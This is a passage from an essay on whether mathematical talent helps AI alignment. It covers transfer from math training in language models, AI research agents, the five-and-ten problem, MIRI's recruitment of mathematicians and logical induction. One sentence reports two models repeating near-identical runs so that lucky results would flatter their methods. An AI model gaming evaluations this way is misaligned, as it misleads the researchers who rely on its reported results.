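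Most of the index of 29 comes from one test of questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10 to 28 percent, so it is weak evidence of broad transfer. Without that test, the index would be about 5. One planning test similarly dominates the index for other reasoning, since the original model scored 11 percent on it and every trained copy scored at least 65. The original model may have scored so low because it gave answers in a form the test doesn't accept, and training may have fixed that without making it better at planning. The index can also be huge when mathematics barely improves, which is why the SFT copy in the third row of the table got 742 for other reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) gives a more cautious account, in which RL does less damage than SFT outside mathematics but produces only limited gains there.

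Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models. In their detailed results, all nine SFT models got worse at tasks that needed little reasoning, and five of the six RL models got better. These models also differed in size, training data and design, so the experiment with copies of one model is better evidence.

Their explanation is that SFT changes a model much more than RL does. When they asked for an email resigning from a job, the SFT copy made 158 word choices that the original model would have ranked differently. Many were remarks like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution. The RL copy made 14 such choices. RL works with answers the model already produces, so it can raise the chance of good ones without changing much else. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the copy that changed less also did better, and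 the two kinds of training differ in other ways.

### Long solutions and different starting points

SFT does sometimes transfer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five training strategies, using existing models and some they trained themselves. The table shows the number of general reasoning tests on which each model beat a comparable one without the mathematical training. The rows involve different starting models, so small differences between rows mean little.

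| Training strategy | Model | Tests that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on mathematical text | DeepSeekMath | 6 of 8 |
| Further pretraining on mathematical text | Rho-Math | 4 of 8 |
| SFT on science and mathematics questions | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 |
| SFT on short mathematical solutions | Two models | 2 of 8 each |
| SFT on long solutions | LIMO | 6 of 6 |
| SFT on long solutions | s1.1 | 5 of 6 |
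| RL on mathematics problems | Qwen2.5-32B-SimpleRL | 3 of 4 |

LIMO was trained on only 817 mathematical solutions, but these were long and included checks and second attempts. Its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 26.4 to 44.5 percent. To test whether length mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same questions as s1.1, but with solutions that another model had shortened. Their model did worse than s1.1 on five of the six tests.

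The model therefore probably transferred a habit of working at length and checking, which it could have learned from other subjects too. LIMO's answers on one logic test became more than five times as long. Extra thinking time may likewise explain some of chess players' lead on the Tower of London puzzle. The 817 examples can hardly have taught a model to reason from scratch. They may have worked more like the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, which prompted students to use something they already knew.

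Researchers now dispute how much credit RL deserves. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat RL with suitable training data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that the experiments behind RL's reputation varied a lot, and that Huan and colleagues trained for a relatively short time.

The effect also depends on which model is trained. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. RL made both better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. If Huan and colleagues had started with Gemma, they might have reached a less encouraging conclusion.

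Cheng and colleagues think that RL mainly changes which strategies a model uses. In their simplified mathematical model, RL on mathematics keeps the strategies that the training problems support most, in their original proportions, and eliminates the rest. Suppose that on a new kind of problem a language model uses strategy A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and that training leaves only A and B. It will now use B 37.5 percent of the time (30/80), which helps if B is the only strategy that works, but it will no longer solve the problem if only C works.

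Their measurements partly fit this account. After RL, the average number of different strategies that Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. RL may have made some very rare strategies common, or the model may have found new ones.

Training in other subjects may also improve mathematics more easily than training in mathematics improves other subjects. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a small model on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed when it was trained on anything else. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a model further training on puzzles alone, and the share of hard mathematics problems it could solve, given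 many attempts, rose from 16 to 36 percent. The model had presumably been trained on plenty of mathematics beforehand, so the puzzles may have helped it use knowledge it already had. By contrast, *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on mathematics failed at programming and vice versa, including models that had no earlier language training.

### Shared methods and shared topics

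*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model improves more at a topic such as probability when it trains on problems from another topic that share a method than when it trains on problems from the topic itself.

The study used 2,000 problems covering two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), and two methods of solution. One method is to find an invariant, something that stays the same while everything else changes. The other, double counting, is to count the same collection in two ways. For example, if you ask everyone at a party how many hands they shook and add up the answers, the total is twice the number of handshakes, so it must be even.

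Goudarzi and colleagues trained two copies of a model to prepare for probability problems that need an invariant. One learned from 450 worked solutions to combinatorics problems that use invariants, and the other from 450 worked solutions to probability problems that use double counting. The first set shared the target's method and the second shared its topic. They repeated this with each of the four combinations of topic and method as the target, so every set served once as the same-method set and once as the same-topic set. The overall result therefore couldn't come from one set being better written.

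All five models scored higher on all four targets after training on problems that shared the target's method than after training on problems that shared only its topic. The average advantage was 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, with number theory, geometry and two other methods, it was 14.3 points, again with no exceptions. The same-topic problems were closer to the targets in wording, so superficial similarity can't explain the result. For one model, training on same-topic problems that used a different method lowered its scores.

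This fits the theory of shared elements well if methods count as elements. It also matches what Lehman and colleagues proposed about graduate students, who seemed to carry over the rules they had practised. But every problem was mathematical, and an AI system wrote them all, with a filter that kept only those where the intended method came naturally. Few research problems outside mathematics have such a clear method. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) offers some support from beyond mathematics. When models learned from a stronger model's feedback on programming or science questions, their mathematics generally improved, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions.

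### From models to people

These experiments rule out selection more completely than any study of people can, but they are weak evidence about mathematicians. Goudarzi and colleagues note that people sort problems through a different process from the one that adjusts a model during training. A model has also already been trained on text about nearly every subject before its mathematical training begins, so the mathematical training may only need to bring out what it learned earlier. A mathematician who enters a new field usually has to learn the subject first.

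Language models also fail differently from people. Much of the difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) lies in how much the model forgets, whereas studying algebra doesn't make a person forget how to write a letter. Training on the same problems can also have opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma, so there is little reason to expect a human brain to respond like either model.

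Zhou and colleagues begin by claiming that learning mathematics improves people's general reasoning. The evidence from schools supports only a narrower claim, so it doesn't justify treating the models' results as a guide to people. The experiments are more useful as a source of ideas to test. For example, researchers could teach one group of students the same method in another topic and a second group a different method in the target topic, then see which group does better.

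### Famous proofs and rejected papers

During 2026, AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures. Before that, in an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the hardest problems AI could solve were at about the level of a student contest. He also thought that models reasoned much better about inequalities than about algebraic geometry, even though they knew a great deal about both.

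Progress on open-ended research has been less impressive. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. The agents were models that could run code, search the web and carry out experiments. Each had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

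They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas similar to the researchers' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

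Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. However, a run with a different model and different software failed in much the same ways.

Part of the gap exists because proofs are easy to check. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, so developers can reward a model for correct ones, but no program can reliably confirm that a research question is worth asking. This can't be the whole explanation, because models have also struggled with research that can be scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models had to invent a training technique to rival a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude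 Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that lucky results would make their methods look better.

Feedback in that task was numerical, but slow, expensive and noisy, whereas a proof checker never accepts a bad argument by chance. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still failed to match its results, so a lack of original ideas wasn't the only problem.

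The gap seems to be closing. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65 percent on Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt. Models still differ a lot. When the company Prime Intellect had several of them try to speed up the training of a small language model, some, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, did far better than the rest, but none invented a fundamentally new method. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evaluation organisation METR estimates that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of that acceleration.

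Faster overall progress doesn't show how quickly models' judgment about open-ended questions is improving. Nobody has yet repeated Kirgis and colleagues' test with the newest models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes AI systems as proposing and testing ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Would mathematical AI help with alignment?

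AI that is brilliant at mathematics might help alignment more than it helps other AI research. Most progress in building powerful models comes from more computing power, better data, and trial and error, and the mathematics involved is often college-level. But some alignment researchers want to prove things about how any agent would behave in very general circumstances. If a shortage of mathematical skill is holding them back, better mathematical AI should help them a lot.

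This argument depends on people using AI's mathematical ability for alignment. A good theory of how neural networks learn would also help developers build more powerful systems, though it would help alignment more.

A more serious difficulty is that the famous conjectures were already precise statements in well-developed fields, while much of the mathematics that alignment needs may not exist in that form. Existing tools, such as probability theory and logic, may well be enough to express the problems, but someone still has to choose a simplified model that behaves like real AI systems and work out which of its features matter at a realistic scale. A proof checker can't confirm that the model resembles a real system, because it only checks theorems about the model. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly at a similar kind of judgment when they drew broad conclusions from a few small, hand-picked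 datasets.

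## Do the conceptual problems of alignment call for mathematical talent?

In the five-and-ten problem, a computer program whose only goal is to get as much money as possible must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Under some decision rules that look reasonable, it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this problem in *Embedded Agency* to argue that researchers don't yet understand what making a decision involves. It is a useful test case for mathematical talent because one can work through the whole problem and identify where the mathematics stops.

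Most theories of rational choice fit someone playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside. An AI system, however, is part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation, call such a system an embedded agent. If it knows its own code, it may be able to work out what it will do before acting.

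### The five-and-ten problem

The agent knows its own code and knows that each bill pays its face value. Before choosing, it spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. You would expect it to find no such proof and to take the $10.

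But Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, guarantees that there is one. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof, and that the agent has time to find it.
2. According to S, the $5 pays more, so the agent's code makes it take the $5.
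3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In textbook logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows its own code.
6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

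Everything the agent has proved is true. But the second half of S is true only because the agent never takes the $10, and its proof of S is the reason it never does. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent needs plenty of time to find the proof.

An agent could instead treat such a statement as irrelevant, as Attridge and Inglis's mathematics pupils tended to. It would then draw no conclusion about the $10 from S, but it would also have no estimate to compare with the $5. The same problem arises in probability theory, where the probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the probability of any outcome of taking it.

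One of several repairs Demski and Garrabrant consider is to have the agent look for short proofs first and act on whatever it learns about the two payments. This works here because the honest proof is very short. But a more complicated payment rule that pays the same amounts makes the honest proof longer and barely lengthens the spurious one, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

Another repair is to make the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour. For example, a robot might almost always turn left, and turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It can now calculate what would happen if it turned right, but the calculation assumes that its circuits are damaged. The robot may then mistakenly keep turning left to avoid the trouble that damage would bring.

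The agent could also occasionally take each action at random, without being able to predict when. After enough rounds it learns that the $10 bill is worth $10. This is the best of the repairs, but it fails when other people can predict the agent. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its code. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, so the agent would learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though it would lose the job if it stole habitually.

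### Where the mathematics stops

Löb's theorem is mathematics, and so are the questions of how long a spurious proof has to be and whether random experiments lead an agent to the right estimates. The question that comes first is what "if I took the $10" should mean for an agent that certainly won't take it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the answer seems obvious to us because we look at the problem from outside, having already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and can imagine putting a different agent in its place. The agent doesn't have this outside view. Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no "correct" answer, but people do manage to take the $10, so something still needs explaining.

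There are rival proposals. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* treats a reliable choice as if it were a commitment made in advance. One reader agreed that this solves the five-and-ten problem but objected that it amounts to setting the action by hand, which may give wrong answers in other puzzles. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes erasing some of what the agent knows and then asking what it should do in that imagined state.

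A mathematician can prove what an agent would do under each definition. But many definitions would make the agent take the $10, and no theorem establishes which one is the right account of "what if". Choosing one requires a list of properties that a good definition should have. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion from 2026, argues that making this list requires philosophical progress, because the thing being defined is an impossible event. In Simon's terms, the problem is ill-defined because it lacks a definite test for solutions.

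Still, it took mathematics to find the problem. In the informal version in the wiki entry *5-and-10*, an agent reasons that if it chooses the $5, and it always chooses the larger amount, then $5 must be more than $10. Löb's theorem shows that even a carefully designed agent can reason its way to choosing the $5 without making any logical error. Somebody who didn't know the theorem would probably have dismissed the problem as a silly mistake that any competent programmer would avoid.

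### Talent without quick feedback

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that paying "geniuses" from other fields $5 million each would produce great alignment work. He means people from fields where it quickly becomes clear which results are good. He argues that they might not do equally great work where feedback is slow, and that they chose fields where their talent would be visible, which may not be where the world most needed it. Most of them, in his view, probably also lack whatever alignment requires, because it is rare. He adds that they "cannot tell the difference between good and bad work", and that the people paying them can't either.

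The point about rarity is compatible with recruiting mathematicians. If mathematical ability and conceptual skill have a correlation of 0.5, most top mathematicians will lack the conceptual skill needed, but each is still far more likely to have it than a random person. Yudkowsky concedes something similar about talented people who are interested and have done their reading, especially if they are still in their twenties. He writes that in a world that handled the problem well, half the people going into string theory would have moved into alignment and made real progress. So he seems to doubt this way of recruiting theorists more than he doubts their ability.

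Testing the point about feedback would require comparing the same people's work under quick and slow feedback. Olympiad scores predict success in mathematical research, where feedback is slower but still reliable, since a proof is either valid or not. Forecasting is a little closer to alignment, and puzzle scores predicted forecasters' accuracy only weakly, probably in part because the forecasters were an unusually intelligent group. This mildly supports Yudkowsky, but forecasters eventually learn the answer, which alignment researchers may not.

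His claim that outsiders can't recognise good work should be easier to test. Researchers could collect old alignment proposals, including some with serious flaws that the field found only later, and ask mathematicians and experienced alignment researchers to find the flaws. If the mathematicians did badly, he would have a strong case. But he also thinks that the field can't distinguish real progress from noise. If so, the field's opinion of a newcomer, good or bad, is worth little.

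This disagreement rests on a distinction between processing power and judgement. Processing power lets someone follow a long derivation quickly and hold many parts of it in mind, while good judgement lets them notice that the derivation answers the wrong question. Mathematics clearly selects for processing power. If it selects less strongly for the kind of judgement alignment needs, the next question is whether mathematicians could learn that judgement.

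An hour of training improved political forecasts, so people can learn some kinds of judgement when their teachers know which mistakes are common. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know how to train others to notice the difficulties he noticed, but the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests an exercise. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), he tells beginners to invent complete proposals for a safe and useful AI and then work out the fundamental reason each one fails. He thinks they should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, though he acknowledges that he offers the advice without evidence. A trial could randomly assign newcomers to this exercise or to the same number of hours of reading, and then ask both groups to criticise proposals that neither had seen.

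### Physicists and streetlights

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) agrees that most people in the field work on the wrong things, but recommends recruiting people with more technical skill. He compares alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on getting an AI to report what it knows even when somebody or something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for another kind of work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces some small results, feels that he is making progress, and gets more funding. After many such cases, the field consists mostly of people like Bob, whether or not the problems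 they work on are important.

Wentworth thinks that people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc can do better than this, because they can see where to start on the hard problems. He means knowledge as well as intelligence, since a physicist knows many methods and may notice that a new problem resembles one they can already solve. He doesn't insist on the formal qualification (he has only an undergraduate degree himself), but after trying to train people he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

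This argument partly fits the laboratory evidence, since a person who knows a hundred methods has more chances to notice a useful similarity. But some of the students Gick and Holyoak tested borrowed a bad idea from a similar problem, so finding a place to start doesn't always lead to progress.

Wentworth's main example is ILIAD, an alignment theory conference where he thought many attendees were making progress. But by his own account, people who see no way forward tend to leave the field. A conference of theorists will therefore be full of people who, like Bob, believe they have one. Showing that the physicists' confidence is better founded than Bob's would require comparing what physicists and people like Bob had achieved several years later.

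A critical reviewer of the essay says Wentworth gets some checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in a well-known training programme, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems where progress is possible. Another reviewer found the account of streetlighting insightful but thought that people with good research taste can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity. The history of AI gives some reason for caution about condemning a whole line of work. Many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow imitation that made no real progress towards intelligence, but larger versions of those networks led to today's models.

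### Problems that are hard to point out

Benson-Tilsen goes further than Wentworth. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he calls alignment more a philosophical or conceptual problem about the nature of minds than a mathematical one, and says that pointing people at the parts that matter doesn't seem to work. In his *Abstract advice*, he says that researchers have barely addressed basic questions such as what values are, and that anyone who talks only about neat mathematical or empirical matters will be looking where it is easy to look rather than where the answers are likely to be.

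He sees some use for mathematics. He compares aligning a superhuman AI to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, he says, most theoretical work on agents is like "mathematicians screwing around", which is healthy and eventually leads to calculus. A moon mission needs calculus, but getting there this way takes a very long time.

His evidence is about ten years of his own attempts, plus some mentoring whose success he says he can't judge. He doesn't compare, for example, mathematicians and philosophers who received the same introduction. He also offers several explanations for why pointing fails, including that people won't stay with an unresolved question for years, and that perhaps nobody so far has been intelligent enough. If intelligence is missing, more mathematicians would help. His examples of the patience he has in mind are Alexander Grothendieck and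 Peter Scholze, both mathematicians famous for rebuilding the foundations of their subjects. An employer who took his argument seriously might still recruit from mathematics departments, but would look for people who create concepts rather than the fastest problem-solvers.

The five-and-ten problem is also a partial counterexample, since it is a conceptual difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant explain in a few pages any mathematician can follow. It may not be among the problems Benson-Tilsen considers most important. But nobody can check that those problems are the important ones unless someone can describe them to others.

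Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, is more concerned about strategic competence, which includes judging which problems matter and whether one's work will do more good than harm. In the same 2026 discussion, he argues that humanity has far too little of it relative to its technical abilities, and that the average level among people working on AI risk falls as more people join them. The post that started the discussion complains that top mathematicians are moving to the AI company OpenAI without having thought for five minutes about the danger of human extinction.

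*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai's 2025 essay, is about safety problems that decision-makers don't recognise. A company might wait for a solution to a well-known problem before releasing a system, then release it with an obscure problem unsolved. On this view, a brilliant mathematician who quickly solves the well-known problem could make things worse. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, raises a similar worry, that AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence may lag behind their skill at mathematics and coding.

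Dai's argument is more about what mathematicians should work on, and for whom, than about whether they would be good at it. A commenter replied that average competence may not matter, because organisations can let a few people with good strategic judgement set the direction for many technical specialists. That works only if those few people can be identified, and Dai answered that even the early thinkers about AI risk were far from highly competent in this sense. Tetlock's results also suggest modesty, since experts on politics predicted events less accurately than simple statistical rules did. Mathematicians may be poor strategists, but it isn't clear which profession would supply better ones.

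### Choosing definitions

Some defenders of mathematicians argue that mathematics takes judgement as well as processing power. AI can now do much of the calculating and proving, so they think the most valuable thing a person can contribute is taste, the ability to pick good questions and definitions. Mathematicians spend their careers developing this taste. The most famous of them often created new fields, which takes more than solving problems that others have already stated.

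An example from game theory shows what taste in definitions involves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A cautious program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then betray an equivalent program with different spacing. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a better rule, under which a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble with the $10 bill, two programs that follow this rule cooperate.

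Levine, a mathematician who wrote the paper to recruit other mathematicians, also gives two definitions of an agent's goal. In the definition from economics, a goal is a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent acts to maximize its expected value. In the definition from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution *g* over observations, and the agent acts to avoid surprising observations, where the surprise of an observation *x* is −log *g*(*x*). If a creature's *g* puts nearly all the probability on a body temperature of 37°C, being cold is very surprising, so the creature puts on a coat.

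These sound like rival theories of the mind, one about wanting and the other about predicting. But if we set

*u* = log *g*(*x*₁) + log *g*(*x*₂) + … ,

with one term for each observation, then making expected surprise as low as possible is the same as making expected utility as high as possible. The real difference is in an extra term in the second theory, which makes the agent value information for its own sake. An agent of the first kind values information only if it helps with something else. The mathematics has turned a vague disagreement about goals and predictions into a narrower one about curiosity, and a researcher could look for signs of curiosity in an AI system's behaviour. That is conceptual progress, and it is the kind of thing mathematicians are good at.

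The mathematics also shows that, without further assumptions, we can't infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour, however much of it we observe. This is because many combinations of beliefs and goals lead to the same behaviour. For example, a drone that puts a pizza down on a motorway may have a harmless goal and a bad map, or a harmful goal and an accurate map.

The weakness of the argument from taste is that mathematicians acquired theirs by looking for definitions that lead to good theorems, and such definitions can have little to do with real AI systems. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth warns against never making an idea precise, and against making it precise too early with whatever definition is at hand. Philosophers may be more prone to the first mistake and mathematicians to the second. One could test whether mathematical taste carries over by asking mathematicians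 and others to define something like "deception by an AI", then having people who don't know who wrote each definition try it on difficult cases.

### How much of alignment is ill-defined?

The critics' arguments matter less if only a small part of alignment is like the five-and-ten problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports the mathematician Xiaoyu He's view that "many unsolved problems in AI safety are substantively mathematical". *Learning Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives examples. A model may do well in training and then act unsafely because its inputs have changed, because an attacker has chosen the worst possible prompt, or because its training rewarded the wrong thing. Theorists can try to prove when such failures must happen, and experimenters can measure how often they do.

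Some ill-defined problems can also become well-defined as people work on them. Simon saw this pattern in the design of houses and battleships. In alignment, an example begins with AIXI, the standard theoretical model of a perfectly rational learner. AIXI is an imaginary agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. In a 2019 informal survey, Demski and Garrabrant objected that AIXI stands outside its world and is much bigger than that world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to state such objections precisely and prove that the failures occur. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a mathematical framework for agents that are uncertain about their own behaviour as well as their surroundings.

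But proving that the old theory fails doesn't provide a new one that works, and somebody had to see what was wrong with AIXI before anyone could prove it. The participant who called for philosophical progress thinks many problems in this area are either ill-defined or too hard, and that the challenge is to state them in a manageable form without losing "all their relevance to AI". A working mathematician in the same discussion agreed.

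Even ordinary engineering has an ill-defined step. Levine divides making an AI system into five stages: defining the behaviour you want, measuring it, training the system, testing it and deploying it. In an imaginary example, a tool for proving inequalities gives a correct, machine-checked proof of a statement weaker than the one the user meant. The mistake is in the definition. An app that recommends videos might aim to benefit its users but measure benefit by watch time, in which case anger and addiction would count as success. Levine says that defining and measuring need philosophers and economists as well as mathematicians.

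One could estimate how much of alignment is ill-defined by giving alignment researchers a list of precisely stated problems and asking how much solving each one would help. Levine has published such a list online, for which the AI models Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems. If AI can write precise problems in bulk and solve many of them, the scarce skill is knowing which ones matter. That strengthens the case for mathematicians with good taste and weakens it for those who are merely very good at proofs.

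### Hiring mathematicians on trial

Even Yudkowsky accepts that talented people have better odds, so one could pay some great mathematicians to try alignment for a year. The usual objection is that people at that level won't work on problems that don't interest them, whatever the pay. MIRI's advisers told Yudkowsky this when he asked about recruiting top mathematicians such as Terence Tao. But some mathematicians have left good university posts for hedge funds, and by 2026 the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman had gone to OpenAI to work on safety.

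A trial also takes experienced researchers' time, because they must advise the newcomers and judge their work. How much an employer learns from the trial depends on how well they judge. Suppose that 12 of every 100 top mathematicians would be excellent at conceptual research, which is the figure for a correlation of 0.5.

| Judges praise the work of | Number praised out of 100 | Share of those praised who are excellent |
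|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of the excellent, 10 percent of the rest | About 20 | 55 percent |
| 75 percent of the excellent, 25 percent of the rest | 31 | 29 percent |
| 50 percent of both | 50 | 12 percent |

A year's trial with good judges picks out a group in which more than half are excellent. If the judges can't recognise good work, the employer has paid for 100 trials and learned nothing about who is excellent. Yudkowsky's remark about recognising good work therefore matters more to this plan than his doubts about geniuses.

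An employer could check the judges cheaply before hiring anybody. Two judges could separately grade the same papers, a mix of work by newcomers and established researchers, without knowing who wrote them. If their grades hardly agree, the trials aren't worth running yet. Agreement would give the employer a consistent standard, though the judges may still share the same mistaken ideas.

Yudkowsky has more hope, though still not much, for a plan in which funders support people who seem likely to do good work, and someone also credibly promises a large reward to anyone who is later judged to have done it. Work is easier to judge later because other researchers have had time to build on it or find the flaw. The longitude prize worked in a similar way, although it had a clear test of success.

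## What mathematicians have done in alignment so far

An employer could also look at what happened when mathematicians moved into alignment, but there are only a handful of well-known cases, the mathematicians chose the field themselves, and researchers have no agreed measure of their success. An employer can learn from their careers what mathematicians have contributed, but not whether other people would have done better.

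### MIRI's workshops

MIRI set out to recruit mathematicians. Its strategy for 2013 moved most of its effort to mathematical research on what it called "Friendly AI" (MIRI, 2013). It classed the open questions that could already be stated clearly as mathematics problems and the rest as philosophy problems. It hoped the philosophy problems would eventually become mathematics problems, as the vague idea of information had when Claude Shannon defined it mathematically in 1948.

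MIRI also had practical reasons. Good philosophical work on the subject was hard to buy, whereas a mathematician could quickly understand a precise problem and might enjoy it without caring about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours of its being posted online.

A commenter on MIRI's post *Building toward a Friendly AI team* objected that the plan seemed to involve one philosophical thinker and a team of mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosophical thinker's mistakes. The commenter wanted a team closer to an even split between the two.

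MIRI held workshops before hiring anyone. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended five workshops that year. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics. Only three held faculty positions, and almost all were under 30 with few publications. So MIRI was mostly testing promising young people rather than mathematicians already famous for their research.

MIRI estimated that it published about as much alignment research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined, but its lists of open problems led to less independent work by outsiders than it had hoped. In its review, MIRI said that people who work on such a problem for a mathematics journal can spend all day on something that looks close to alignment but has no value for it. MIRI was judging relevance by its own theory of alignment, so another organisation might have valued the outsiders' work more.

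### Logical induction

The best-known result of this programme is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. It formalises the question of how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement it hasn't yet proved or disproved.

Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what one knows. Anyone who knows the definition of π would have to know its trillionth digit, but a sensible person who hasn't calculated it would give a 10 percent chance that it is a 7.

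Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A price of 10 cents represents 10 percent confidence. Prices change every day while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs. As Levine explains, the prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profit with limited risk.

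Suppose that every day a market offers a new share that pays $1 if a particular digit of π is a 7. The digit is always too far along to calculate that day, and the price is always 15 cents. A program that sold these shares would collect 15 cents for each and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents. By waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, it could limit its risk and still make unlimited profit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 15 cents. If the digits have no pattern that a fast program could exploit, the price must approach 10 cents.

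The main theorem is that a computer can calculate prices like this for every statement. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Combine all the trading programs into one large trader, and give each program a limited budget so that the total possible loss is limited too. If any program could make unlimited profit, so could the large trader.
2. Each day, look for prices at which the large trader can't gain. With only one statement, this is easy. If the trader would buy at any price, charge $1, because nobody can profit by paying $1 for a share that pays at most $1. If it would sell at any price, charge nothing. Otherwise, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, because the rules make traders adjust their orders gradually as prices change. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to many statements at once.
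3. A computer can only approximate these prices, but it can keep the possible gain below 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on. The gains can't add up to more than $1, so the large trader never makes unlimited profit, and neither does any program inside it.

This one condition implies that prices settle down over time and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. It also implies that the market eventually gives high prices to theorems that follow a pattern before anyone proves them. Levine suggests that a program playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against another program could use such estimates to judge how likely its opponent is to cooperate before finding a proof.

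This is a good example of a philosophical question becoming a mathematical one, as MIRI had hoped. But the guarantees apply in the long run and barely constrain the price on any particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It also covers only what an agent should believe, so an agent that is certain it won't take the $10 bill still needs a definition of what would happen if it did.

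### Disagreement about the results

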